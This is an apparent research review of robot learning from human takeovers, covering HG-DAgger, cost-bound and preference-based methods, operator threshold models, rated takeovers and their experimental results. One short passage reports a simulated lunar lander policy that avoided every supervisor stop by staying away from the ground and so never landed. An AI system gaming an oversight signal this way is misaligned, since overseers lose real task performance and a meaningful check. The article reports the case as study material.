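# Adding ratings and preference questions to robot learning from human takeovers

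## What does a takeover tell the robot, and what does it leave out?

Learning from takeovers is a way of training a robot while it works. A human operator watches the robot, takes over when it does something unacceptable, steers it out of trouble and hands control back. The robot later trains on what the operator did. Engineers have used the method to teach cars to weave between obstacles and robot arms to fold clothes. Someone usually has to supervise a half-trained robot anyway, so collecting the training data takes little extra work. But the data are coarse, because a takeover marks behavior as unacceptable and the operator gives no feedback on the rest. Several research groups have therefore proposed asking the operator for more feedback, such as a grade for each takeover or a choice between two recordings.

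### The takeover loop

The robot learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes (camera images, its own speed and position) to what it does next. In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers record people doing the task and fit the policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. In their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, Welte and Rayyes (2025) name the well-known fault of this approach, covariate shift, in which the situations in the training data differ from those the robot meets once it runs on its own. For example, a small steering error puts a self-driving car where no human driver went. The policy has no data there, so the next error tends to be larger.

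*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations an expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of controlling the robot itself. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the upper limit is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, whereas errors that did not compound would add up to one.

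Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy run and make its own mistakes. An expert then supplies the right action for every situation the policy visited, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. Mistakes now grow in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. But the expert's job is hard, because it means choosing actions while the policy drives. In a common variant, a weighted coin toss at each time step decides whether the expert's action or the policy's takes effect. People steer by feedback, so a driver whose inputs work only some of the time feels this as lag and may overcorrect while a half-trained policy has partial control of a real vehicle.

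Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, made these objections and proposed the loop that most later work builds on. The name stands for human-gated DAgger, because the human decides who drives. The policy runs until the operator judges that the robot has entered an unsafe situation; the operator then has sole control until he or she hands it back. In symbols, the action $a_t$ that the robot carries out at step $t$ is

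$$a_t = \begin{cases}\pi_H(x_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=1\\ \pi_{N_i}(o_t) & \text{if } g(x_t)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_H$ is the operator, $\pi_{N_i}$ is the robot's policy in training round $i$, $x_t$ is the true situation and $o_t$ is the part of it that the robot's sensors pick up. The gate $g$ equals 1 when the operator considers the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the steps with $g=1$ enter the training set. After each round the policy trains again on everything collected so far.

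Kelly and colleagues tested the loop on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around. Every method started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavioral cloning had one collision and six departures. The team acknowledged that these counts are too small to be strong statistical evidence, though the learning curves from simulation also favor HG-DAgger. They note in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which the human cannot quickly recognize danger and react to it.

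The loop is still in common use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses it to improve clothes folding by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a robot hand. When the operator takes over, the control software blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds so that the fingers do not jump.

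### A threshold and five stretches

To learn anything from the timing of a takeover, one needs a model of why it happened. The usual one has the operator adding up errors. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, suppose that the operator carries an internal cost function $c^*(s,a)$, a score of how bad it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$. The operator sums this score over the last $w$ steps and takes over at step $t$ when

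$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha .$$

$\alpha$ is the intervention threshold. With a window of 30 steps, a takeover at step 35 means that the errors from step 5 to step 35 added up to more than $\alpha$. Many small errors or a single grave one can exceed the threshold. A distracted operator behaves like one with a high threshold.

Suppose that, in the operator's judgment, five stretches of robot behavior have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and that the operator takes over when the cost exceeds 6. The operator then tolerates the first three stretches and takes over in the last two. The robot sees only where the takeovers happened, not the costs, so it can infer that each of the last two stretches was worse than each of the first three. That orders six of the ten possible pairs, but not the three pairs among the tolerated stretches or the pair of stretches with takeovers. The robot also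 can't distinguish the stretch with cost 5, which nearly led to a takeover, from the nearly faultless stretch with cost 1.

This matters when someone trains a policy to avoid takeovers, which is a common objective. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose simulated supervisor stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only from these stops avoided every one by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

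Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that minimize takeovers. In the five-stretch example the difference is 4, because the supervisor never takes over from a robot that always behaves at cost 1 or from one that always behaves at cost 5. A supervisor who stepped in at every departure from the best action would reduce the difference to zero. A higher threshold allows a larger difference. Their supervisors were programs that could only stop the robot. An operator who steers also demonstrates what to do instead, but only for situations that arise after the takeover.

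Most work in the field simulates the operator, so it doesn't test whether people behave as the threshold model assumes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. The ratio between the estimated values of the robot's action and the best available action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments, so people were not reacting to single bad actions. They took over after progress toward the goal had flattened or reversed over a number of steps. This supports the idea that something accumulates over a window of time, but it looks more like lack of progress than error. If that holds more widely, a robot that advances steadily in an ugly or risky way may draw few takeovers. There is also reason for caution about the operators' corrections, the part of the signal that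 HG-DAgger keeps, because they were worse on average than ordinary human demonstrations of the task. All of these findings are limited by the small sample of eight people and the use of a simulator.

### Readings of silence

In the threshold model, a tolerated stretch always means a cost below $\alpha$. Real operators leave the controls alone for several reasons. They may approve of what they see, dislike it but decide that intervening is not worth the bother, be waiting to find out whether the robot recovers without help, or be looking at something else. They may also notice too late, in which case the robot's worst behavior occurs in the seconds before the takeover and is left unmarked.

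Zhu and colleagues ran into most of the awkward cases while collecting data in a driving simulator, without trying to provoke them. Sometimes the operator did not react in time. Sometimes the operator could see the car slowly going wrong and seemed to be giving it a chance to recover. Sometimes the operator took over too late to avoid a crash.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each run was a recording, so everyone saw the same failures, and each person could step in once per run. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who knew the robot's habits better and gave it more time to recover. The lack of a takeover is therefore weaker evidence of approval from an experienced operator than from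 a beginner. Suppose the beginner has a threshold of 4 and the experienced operator has one of 6. On the stretch with cost 5, the beginner takes over and the experienced operator doesn't, so a training set that pools their data contains contradictory labels for the same stretch.

The threshold for taking over probably also changes over time for the same person. Zhu and colleagues expect operators to wait longer as the policy improves, because they trust it to get out of minor trouble. If so, operators would let worse behavior pass without a takeover late in training than at the start. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes Sirius, an earlier system for learning during deployment, as treating takeovers partly as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot and weighting the recorded experience accordingly.

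A later takeover can teach the robot more than an immediate one. In one test, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) fixed the moment of takeover in advance and held the amount of expert data equal. Success after training rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that prompt takeovers taught more. Whichever timing is better, a log of the robot's movements doesn't record whether an operator who let the robot continue approved of its actions or wasn't paying attention.

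### Turning silence into a constraint

HG-DAgger avoids the ambiguity by discarding the stretches where the operator doesn't take over. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed keeping them for training, in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer account and a small counterexample that shows what HG-DAgger loses. A robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a bad place where the operator always takes over and demonstrates the way out, and the right branch avoids that place. HG-DAgger trains only on the demonstrations of the way out, so its training set contains nothing about the fork. A policy that always turns left and then escapes perfectly has zero training error, even though the operator has to take over on every run.

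Expert Intervention Learning fits a cost function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the policy picks whichever action has the lowest cost. Each recorded step gives rise to a constraint. When the operator let the robot carry on, the cost should be no higher than a fixed bound $B$. In the last moments before a takeover it should be above $B$. And where the operator was in control, the action the operator chose should cost less than any alternative. A hinge loss, which is zero when a constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation, turns each of these into something a computer can minimize:

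$$\ell_B = \begin{cases}\max(0,\;Q_\theta(s,a)-B) & \text{for tolerated steps}\\ \max(0,\;B-Q_\theta(s,a)) & \text{for steps just before a takeover}\end{cases}$$

$$\ell_C = \sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')) \quad \text{for the operator's own actions}$$

The total loss is $\ell = \ell_B + \lambda\,\ell_C$, where $\lambda$ weights $\ell_C$ against $\ell_B$. HG-DAgger in effect uses only $\ell_C$. In their driving experiments, Spencer and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $B = 0$ (the specific value of the bound does not matter) and counted the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three meters of driving, as bad.

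All of this assumes that the operator takes over as soon as the robot leaves a region of "good enough" behavior and otherwise leaves it alone. The method does not treat the absence of a takeover as praise, and it aims only for a policy that nobody needs to correct. As a result, $\ell_B$ does not determine the order of stretches within each group. If the bound applies to whole stretches and is set at 6, learned costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for the five stretches make $\ell_B$ zero, but so do costs of 5, 3, 1, 9 and 7, which reverse the order inside each group.

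When a one-tenth-scale car learned a right turn, data from the stretches without intervention made its driving smoother but did not speed up learning. Expert Intervention Learning needed 311 steps of operator control to reach a policy that avoided collisions, against 223 for HG-DAgger. But the HG-DAgger policy weaved, having trained mostly on abrupt recoveries. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. In simulation, however, Expert Intervention Learning also needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger.

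Spencer and colleagues also varied the threshold of a simulated operator and found that a middle value worked best. A very strict operator drove a lot and kept the robot out of varied situations it could have learned from, while a very lax one supplied neither corrections nor demonstrations. In the five-stretch example, the number of pairs put in order is also highest at a middle threshold. A threshold of 6 puts six pairs in order, a threshold of 8 puts four, and thresholds of 0 or 10 put none.

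The assumption is least reliable when operators are inconsistent or slow. When the simulated expert scored similar-looking situations very differently, the performance of both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger levelled off, and more data did not improve it. If the operator takes over late, the method labels bad steps "good enough" and learns a cost function that is too optimistic.

### A model for comparisons

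Putting the 1, the 3 and the 5 in order takes information of another kind, and the simplest kind is a comparison. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians first used for things like ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each stretch $i$ has a total cost $C_i$, the sum of the costs of its steps. The probability that the operator judges stretch $i$ to be worse than stretch $j$ is

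$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_i-C_j)}} .$$

For the stretches with costs 3 and 1, this gives $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, so an operator who sees both will correctly call the second one better about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference in cost, so stretches with costs 9 and 7 give the same figure. The formula for rewards is the same, except that the stretch with the higher total is better.

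During training, the answers are known and the costs are not, so the computer adjusts the cost function until the model's predicted probabilities fit the answers as well as possible. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to short clips of behavior and compared the learned score to the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Human judges could pick one of two clips, call them equal, or say they could not compare them, and the system discarded the pairs they could not compare. The model allows for honest mistakes, and for more of them when two stretches have similar costs, but it has no term for a judge who was not paying attention.

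Proposals to enrich the takeover signal use four kinds of feedback. A rating grades one takeover or one stretch on an ordered scale, and it could separate the 7 from the 9. In a preference query, the operator sees two stretches and says which is better, which could settle any of the four open pairs. In a corrective demonstration, the operator shows how the robot should have acted, possibly in a situation where the operator had let it carry on. Post-hoc annotation means labeling recorded behavior after the robot has stopped or the shift has ended, so the operator can say whether a tolerated stretch was good, barely acceptable or never seen.

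## How much can be recovered without asking the operator anything?

Questions take up the operator's time, and learning from comparisons can require many of them. Zhu and colleagues put the number at more than 5,500 human labels per policy in work on Atari games. The alternative is to learn more from the takeovers that the operator performs anyway. Each takeover provides a comparison between the operator's action and the one the policy would have taken in the same situation. The timing also carries information, because the operator let the robot continue until that moment. If a robot could learn from both, ratings and preference queries might be unnecessary.

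### A comparison inside every takeover

*OHP-RL* (2026) describes the simplest way to use the contrast. Whenever the operator overrides the robot, the system stores the operator's action as preferred and the action the policy had just proposed as rejected. HG-DAgger would have kept only the operator's action. The stored pair has the same form as an answered preference query, although the operator was never asked a question.

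In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rejected action is worth keeping. Their robot arm had to insert three kinds of computer connector and a charger. They cut the periods of operator control into 10-step windows, each a third of a second long, and had the policy generate the actions it would have taken from the start of each one. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a score to these pairs of actions, so that the operator's scored higher than the policy's. They left the policy unchanged, but as it generates a movement, the system nudges that movement toward a higher score.

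The unaided policy succeeded in 69% of 200 trials. Retraining it to imitate the operator's actions during takeovers raised the success rate to 84.5%, and guiding it with the learned score raised the rate to 90.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with imitation alone. The score's advantage depended on two penalties that keep its changes to the robot's actions small, especially near actions from ordinary demonstrations. Without these penalties, the team had to weaken the guidance so much to keep the robot stable that success fell back to 69%.

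The method assumes that the operator's action is better than the policy's, which is not always true. When Tang and colleagues reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs, success fell to 63.5%, below that of the unaided policy. Longer windows also make the comparison less reliable, because the policy's actions all come from a single observation at the start of the window, while the operator reacts to what happens during it.

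*FlowPRO* (2026) avoids that mismatch by rewinding the robot to a point just before its error. The operator puts the objects back where they were, guided by a recorded image, and demonstrates the right behavior from there. Both halves of the pair are then real movements from the same starting point. But collecting this extra information takes extra work from the operator, who has to choose how far to rewind and then reset the scene by hand.

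### Spreading one takeover over predicted situations

A careful operator takes over before anything dangerous happens, so the corrections come from fairly safe situations and dangerous situations never enter the training data. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by applying each correction to situations the robot would have reached if nobody had stopped it.

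In their driving task, the policy proposes an action $a_n$ every 10 steps, or once a second. A prediction model predicts the car's path if it repeated that action for the next 10 steps. The screen shows this path as a row of dots, red if it leads to a collision and green if it is safe. The operator takes over if the path looks unsafe or illegal, or if they want a different one.

At each step under the operator's control, the system records the operator's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the policy would have taken. It also predicts the next $L$ situations, $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_L$, if the robot kept repeating $a_n$. It stores the judgment "$a_h$ is better than $a_n$" for the current situation and for every predicted one. With $L=4$, one step of operator control gives five comparisons, four of them for situations in which the operator never acted.

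The policy $\pi_\theta$ trains on the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid \tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid \tilde s)\big)\big]\;-\;\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s)\big],$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability of an action in place of its reward, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it separates the two actions. It makes the operator's action more likely than the robot's in all the stored situations. The second term is ordinary imitation of the operator in the situations that really occurred.

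The weak point is the copying. A slight turn to the left may be the right correction 20 meters before a parked car and useless two meters before it. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the robot's policy $\pi_n$ can fall short of the operator's policy $\pi_h$ in expected total reward $J$:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)=O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the situations in the comparison data and those that the robot visits. It shrinks as $L$ grows, because the data then reach further along the robot's path. The label error $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the mismatch between the copied pairs of actions and the pairs that the operator and the policy would choose in the predicted situation. It grows with $L$. The last term, $\epsilon$, measures how well training has fitted the comparisons.

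The bound explains why a middle value of $L$ should work best, but it is too loose to give the value. It stops being informative once $\delta_{\text{pref}}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds about 0.07, assuming the constants in the full theorem, the experiments' $\beta$ of 0.1 and $\epsilon=0$. In the driving tests, performance improved as $L$ rose from 2 to 4 and eventually declined at higher values. Four steps are 0.4 seconds, so a correction was useful only a short way into the predicted future. The team used $L=6$ for a task in which a robot arm fits a metal ring over a peg.

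Five students with driving licenses and video game experience took part in the human trial in the MetaDrive driving simulator. After 10,000 steps of training, 2,900 of them under human control, the policy completed 76% of test drives without help. Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier method that learns a value function from takeovers, reached 46% and needed 4,900 human-controlled steps. Expert Intervention Learning, which turns tolerated behavior into a bound on cost, reached 1%.

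These results alone don't show whether the display or the learning rule made the difference. Tests with a simulated operator give better evidence, because the operator used the same forecast to decide when to take over under every method. Predictive Preference Learning still reached 80% after 6,000 steps, compared with 56% for Proxy Value Propagation after 10,000.

The full method succeeded in 81% of drives with the simulated operator, and further tests removed or replaced parts of it. Removing the preference term reduced success to 42%, and removing the imitation term reduced it to 4%. Replacing the robot's rejected actions with random ones reduced success to 38%, so the learner benefits from knowing which specific mistake the operator objected to. Using two other standard preference losses instead gave 35% and 32%. A predictor that assumes all other traffic stands still gave 78%, almost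 as good as the simulator's own forecasts.

Cai and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, applied the idea to a real robot arm with a method called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows, in the space around the arm, the motion the policy predicts for the next 1.5 seconds. During a takeover, the policy still makes a new prediction every half second. While the operator keeps control, PHIL counts each prediction as rejected and pairs it with the movement the robot actually made from that point. When the operator lets go, PHIL counts the latest prediction as accepted. Both movements in a pair start from the same real situation, so PHIL does not need to copy labels into imagined situations.

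With five episodes of corrections per condition, PHIL raised average success from 44.0% under HG-DAgger to 70.3% for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a vision-language-action model. But the HG-DAgger operators had no headset. To separate the two changes, the team trained both methods on takeovers made with the preview, on takeovers made without it, and on a mixture. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

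| Training method | Takeovers without preview | Mixture | Takeovers with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preference pairs (PHIL) | 31% | 12% | 54% |

Preference pairs helped only when the operator had seen the forecast and acted on it every time. They did slightly worse than imitation on ordinary takeovers and far worse on the mixture. Imitation on the mixture came within two points of PHIL's best result. Each task had only 25 test runs per condition, so the small differences may be noise, but the drop to 12% on the mixture occurred on all four tasks. This matters in practice because an operator who sometimes acts on the forecast and sometimes reacts late would produce such a mixture.

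### What the timing adds

The seconds before a takeover are a natural place to look for bad behavior. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) use them to refine vision-language-action models in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. Their system labels the last 10 steps before each takeover undesirable and everything else desirable, including the operator's corrections and all the behavior the operator tolerated. They chose labels over pairwise comparisons because a robot cannot easily return to the same situation and try a different action.

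Training compares the new policy with the old one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For an action $a$ and an observation $o$, let $r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)}$, which is positive if training has made the action more likely. The policy learns to maximize

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0) & \text{for desirable actions}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r) & \text{for undesirable actions,}\end{cases}$$

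where $z_0$ measures how far the new policy as a whole has moved from the old one. The weight $\lambda_D$ is large when the policy's current choice differs from a desirable action, and $\lambda_U$ is large when the current choice is close to an undesirable one.

The tolerated stretches in the five-stretch example, with costs of 1, 3 and 5, therefore get the same label as an expert demonstration, but they probably have little influence at first. The policy produced those actions, so its output already matches them and $\lambda_D$ is close to zero. Most of the learning should come from the corrections and the 10 steps before each takeover.

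That raised average success on four simulated tasks from 40.5% to 48%, while imitating the same data left it at 39%. On a real insertion task, success rose from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when the robot faced a peg of a different color, though each condition had only 20 trials. The 10-step figure is a guess applied to every takeover, whether prompt or late. The operator's estimate of how late each takeover was could replace it.

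*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tried to extract finer distinctions. It used recordings of 120 people who supervised a robot arm placing colored shapes into matching holes and could push the arm wherever they wanted. Wang and Fitzgerald kept the 876 corrections made in the first 90% of the robot's planned path, so that there was enough behavior to study before and after each takeover.

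The behavior after the takeover gives pairs of a familiar kind, in which the corrected path is better than the path the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald compared the two either as wholes or at 30 matching points. For the behavior before the takeover they tested two hypotheses about the value $V(x_t)$ that a person assigns to the robot's behavior at step $t$:

- Under steady decline, every step is worse than the one before, so $V(x_t)>V(x_{t+1})$ until the takeover.
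- Under peak and drop, the value rises to a peak and then falls. Nobody observes the peak, so the training procedure alternates between estimating where it was and refitting the value function.

They judged the learned value functions on two tasks. In goal inference, the computer estimates where the person wanted the shape to go. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and is zero when they match perfectly. In correction forecasting, the computer predicts how many seconds remain until the takeover. The figures below come from the tests they used to choose their final models, and lower is better in both columns.

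| Source of the pairs | Goal inference (divergence) | Forecasting (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| After takeover, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After takeover, 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before takeover, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before takeover, peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

People's actions after taking over were the best evidence of their goal, while the lead-up to the takeover best predicted when they would act. A model that combined the 30-point comparison with steady decline did well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the stronger of its two parts on either. It worked about equally well for people whose data it had not trained on. The timing of takeovers therefore carries information, and that information does not seem to be specific to each person.

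It is less clear how far this information reaches. Under steady decline, comparing only neighboring steps worked better than comparing every earlier step with every later one, which should not happen if the whole lead-up were in the right order. Training also used the true goals, which a robot at work may not know. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to improve a robot's behavior.

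### Models of why people take over

All of these methods depend on some assumption about how people decide to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) make theirs explicit in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning). In their example, a robot moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is likely to step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar and break it. If the jar were plastic, the same person might let the robot carry on. The decision thus depends on what the operator expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much trouble it is to intervene.

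In symbols, if the operator would choose action $a$ in situation $s$, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid a,s)=\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big).$$

$Q$ is the value of an action, and $\hat\pi$ is the operator's mental model of what the robot will do. The constant $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With $c=2$, an operator whose own action would be better by 3 takes over with probability $\Phi(1)\approx 0.84$. If the difference is only 1, the probability is $\Phi(-1)\approx 0.16$. The probability of a takeover rises gradually as the difference grows, rather than jumping from 0 to 1 at $c$.

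MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for what the operator expects the robot to do. It adjusts both until the formula predicts when the operator took over and when they didn't, so every step without a takeover counts as evidence that the action the operator expected from the robot was not much worse than the operator's own. It also trains the policy to imitate the corrections.

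When a real arm had to put a block through a tight hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods improved little. In a study with 10 people, it predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier. MILE also beat or tied every rival in simulation, but this is weaker evidence because the simulated operators decided when to intervene by MILE's own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık also set $c$ by hand for each task, so the engineer partly decides how much a tolerated step means.

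Research on real operators suggests that no constant $c$ would stay right for long. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its attempts if left alone. People were more demanding of the better robot. They were more likely to give it corrections it did not need, and more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse one. Wang, Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the better robot and so miss some of its errors. The result also contradicts Zhu and colleagues' expectation that operators become more patient as a policy improves.

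An inconsistent threshold for taking over leads to wrong labels. Suppose an operator lets a poorly performing robot drop a block in the wrong hole, perhaps because correcting it seems pointless. Action Preference Optimization would label the whole run desirable, and MILE would infer that the robot's actions were nearly as good as the operator's. A researcher could not detect either error from the record.

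The factors that prompt a takeover are also uncertain. MILE uses only the present situation, but Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that people's decisions depend on what the robot has been doing for some time. Using 3,585 corrections from the same 120 people, they predicted takeovers better with several features of the robot's motion than with a single measure of path efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from *Q-OIL* that people respond to a lack of progress. Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished, and the timing of these late corrections did not help to infer their goals.

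### Stretches far below the threshold

Even with a perfect model of the operator, the takeovers in the five-stretch example would not reveal how the three tolerated stretches rank. The record would be identical if their costs of 1, 3 and 5 were swapped among them, so any order a method gives them must come from its assumptions.

If the robot performs stretches with costs of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in that order and the operator takes over in the last, the steady decline hypothesis ranks them correctly. If the order is 5, 1, 3, 7, it wrongly ranks the stretch with cost 5 above the one with cost 1. Peak and drop could handle that order, but not 3, 5, 1, 7, where the value falls, rises and falls again. If a run ends without a takeover, neither hypothesis provides any pairs.

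A threshold that varies helps a little, because the operator will sometimes stop a stretch they usually tolerate. Suppose the threshold varies around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The operator then takes over in about 16% of stretches with cost 5, one in 740 with cost 3, and about one in 3.5 million with cost 1. If the robot repeats the same behavior 18 times without a takeover, the evidence favors a cost of 3 over a cost of 5 by 20 to 1. It takes about 2,200 repetitions without a takeover to favor a cost of 1 over a cost of 3 by the same odds, and that assumes the operator is always watching and never intervenes without reason. If one repetition in a hundred brings an unnecessary takeover, unnecessary takeovers outnumber meaningful ones at cost 3 by about seven to one.

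A learner can still guess at the quality of tolerated behavior by generalizing from the corrections. If operators always steer the car back toward the middle of the lane, a learned value function will probably rank driving slightly off-center below driving in the center, even where operators tolerated it. But this works only for faults that sometimes become serious enough to cause a takeover. If a robot packing groceries always handles the fruit a little more roughly than the operator would like, but never roughly enough for the operator to step in, the takeovers contain no sign of it.

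## What does a rating add?

An operator who has just taken over usually knows how late the takeover was. Learning from Delayed Interventions, the method that Zhu and colleagues built on their threshold model, has the operator rate this delay on a four-level scale and uses the ratings to infer which stretches of the robot's behavior were worse than others. Other methods collect ratings of behavior that the operator does not interrupt, about which takeovers provide the least information.

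### Rating the takeover

The levels describe how far things had gone when the operator took control:

1. The robot has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly or straying a little from the best path.
2. The robot has made a significant mistake. It will crash within 10 steps if nobody intervenes, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. The situation is critical, and the run will end unless the operator acts at once.
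4. The robot has already crashed, or the operator has control but cannot save the run.

Zhu and colleagues used a coarse scale because people are poor at giving exact numbers. The operator can answer right after the takeover or after data collection ends.

The method treats the answer as the intervention threshold $\alpha$ that applied at the time. A stretch $i$ that triggered a takeover then counts as worse than a tolerated stretch $j$ whenever $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$. The proof takes two lines, with $C$ for the total cost of a stretch:

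$$C_i > \alpha_i \;\text{ (the operator took over)}, \qquad C_j \le \alpha_j \;\text{ (the operator did not)}$$

$$\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \;\Rightarrow\; C_i > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge C_j .$$

Suppose levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to thresholds of 2, 6 and 8 in the five-stretch example. The operator takes over in the stretch with cost 9 when the threshold is at level 3, and tolerates the stretch with cost 5 when it is at level 2. The first cost must be above 8 and the second at most 6, so the rule orders the pair. Now suppose the operator takes over in the stretch with cost 3 when the threshold is at level 1. This shows only that the cost is above 2, so the rule can't compare this stretch with the tolerated one, whose cost could be anything up to 6. A method that ignored the threshold and ranked every takeover below every tolerated stretch would get this pair wrong.

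The rating therefore prevents false comparisons, and it also makes a changing threshold useful. If the robot performed all five stretches with the threshold at 2, then at 6, then at 8, the rule would order nine of the ten pairs, compared with six for a fixed threshold of 6. Only the stretches with costs 3 and 5 would remain unordered, because no threshold fell between them. This is a best case, since an improving robot rarely repeats its worst behavior late in training.

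The rule never compares two takeovers directly, even if the operator rated one of them 1 and the other 4. A takeover sets only a minimum for the cost, and a single large error can push the cost far above a low threshold.

The resulting pairs train a cost function $c$ through the Bradley–Terry model. A second loss keeps the costs realistic. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an action $a^*$ that the operator took and trains the cost function to return the size of the noise:

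$$L_{\text{expert}} = \big(c(s, a^*+\epsilon) - \lVert \epsilon \rVert\big)^2 .$$

Finally, the policy learns to imitate the operator wherever the operator acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. It therefore also learns from the lead-up to a late takeover, although the operator never demonstrated what to do there.

### Results with rated takeovers

Human experts supervised simulated cars in three traffic environments. In Highway, the car should drive as far as possible along a four-lane road in 500 steps. In Roundabout, it has to enter the roundabout and leave by the correct exit, and in Intersection, it has to turn left across traffic. A run ends early if the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

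| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 928 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| Preference queries | 513 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |

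The advantage is large on Highway, moderate on Roundabout and limited to safety on Intersection, where completion rates are nearly equal. The other cars in that simulator often crash into each other and block the road, which probably caps the completion rate for every method. Expert Intervention Learning did worst on Highway, probably because late takeovers led it to treat bad driving as good enough.

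The preference queries are the most interesting comparison, because each one also requires an answer from the operator. To choose the questions, Zhu and colleagues trained five imitation policies on different parts of the data and looked for stretches where the policies' actions differed most. They then drew pairs from these stretches and asked which of each pair was better. They used 2,200 queries for Highway, 800 for Roundabout and 1,000 for Intersection, to match the number of takeovers. The baseline also used the noise loss.

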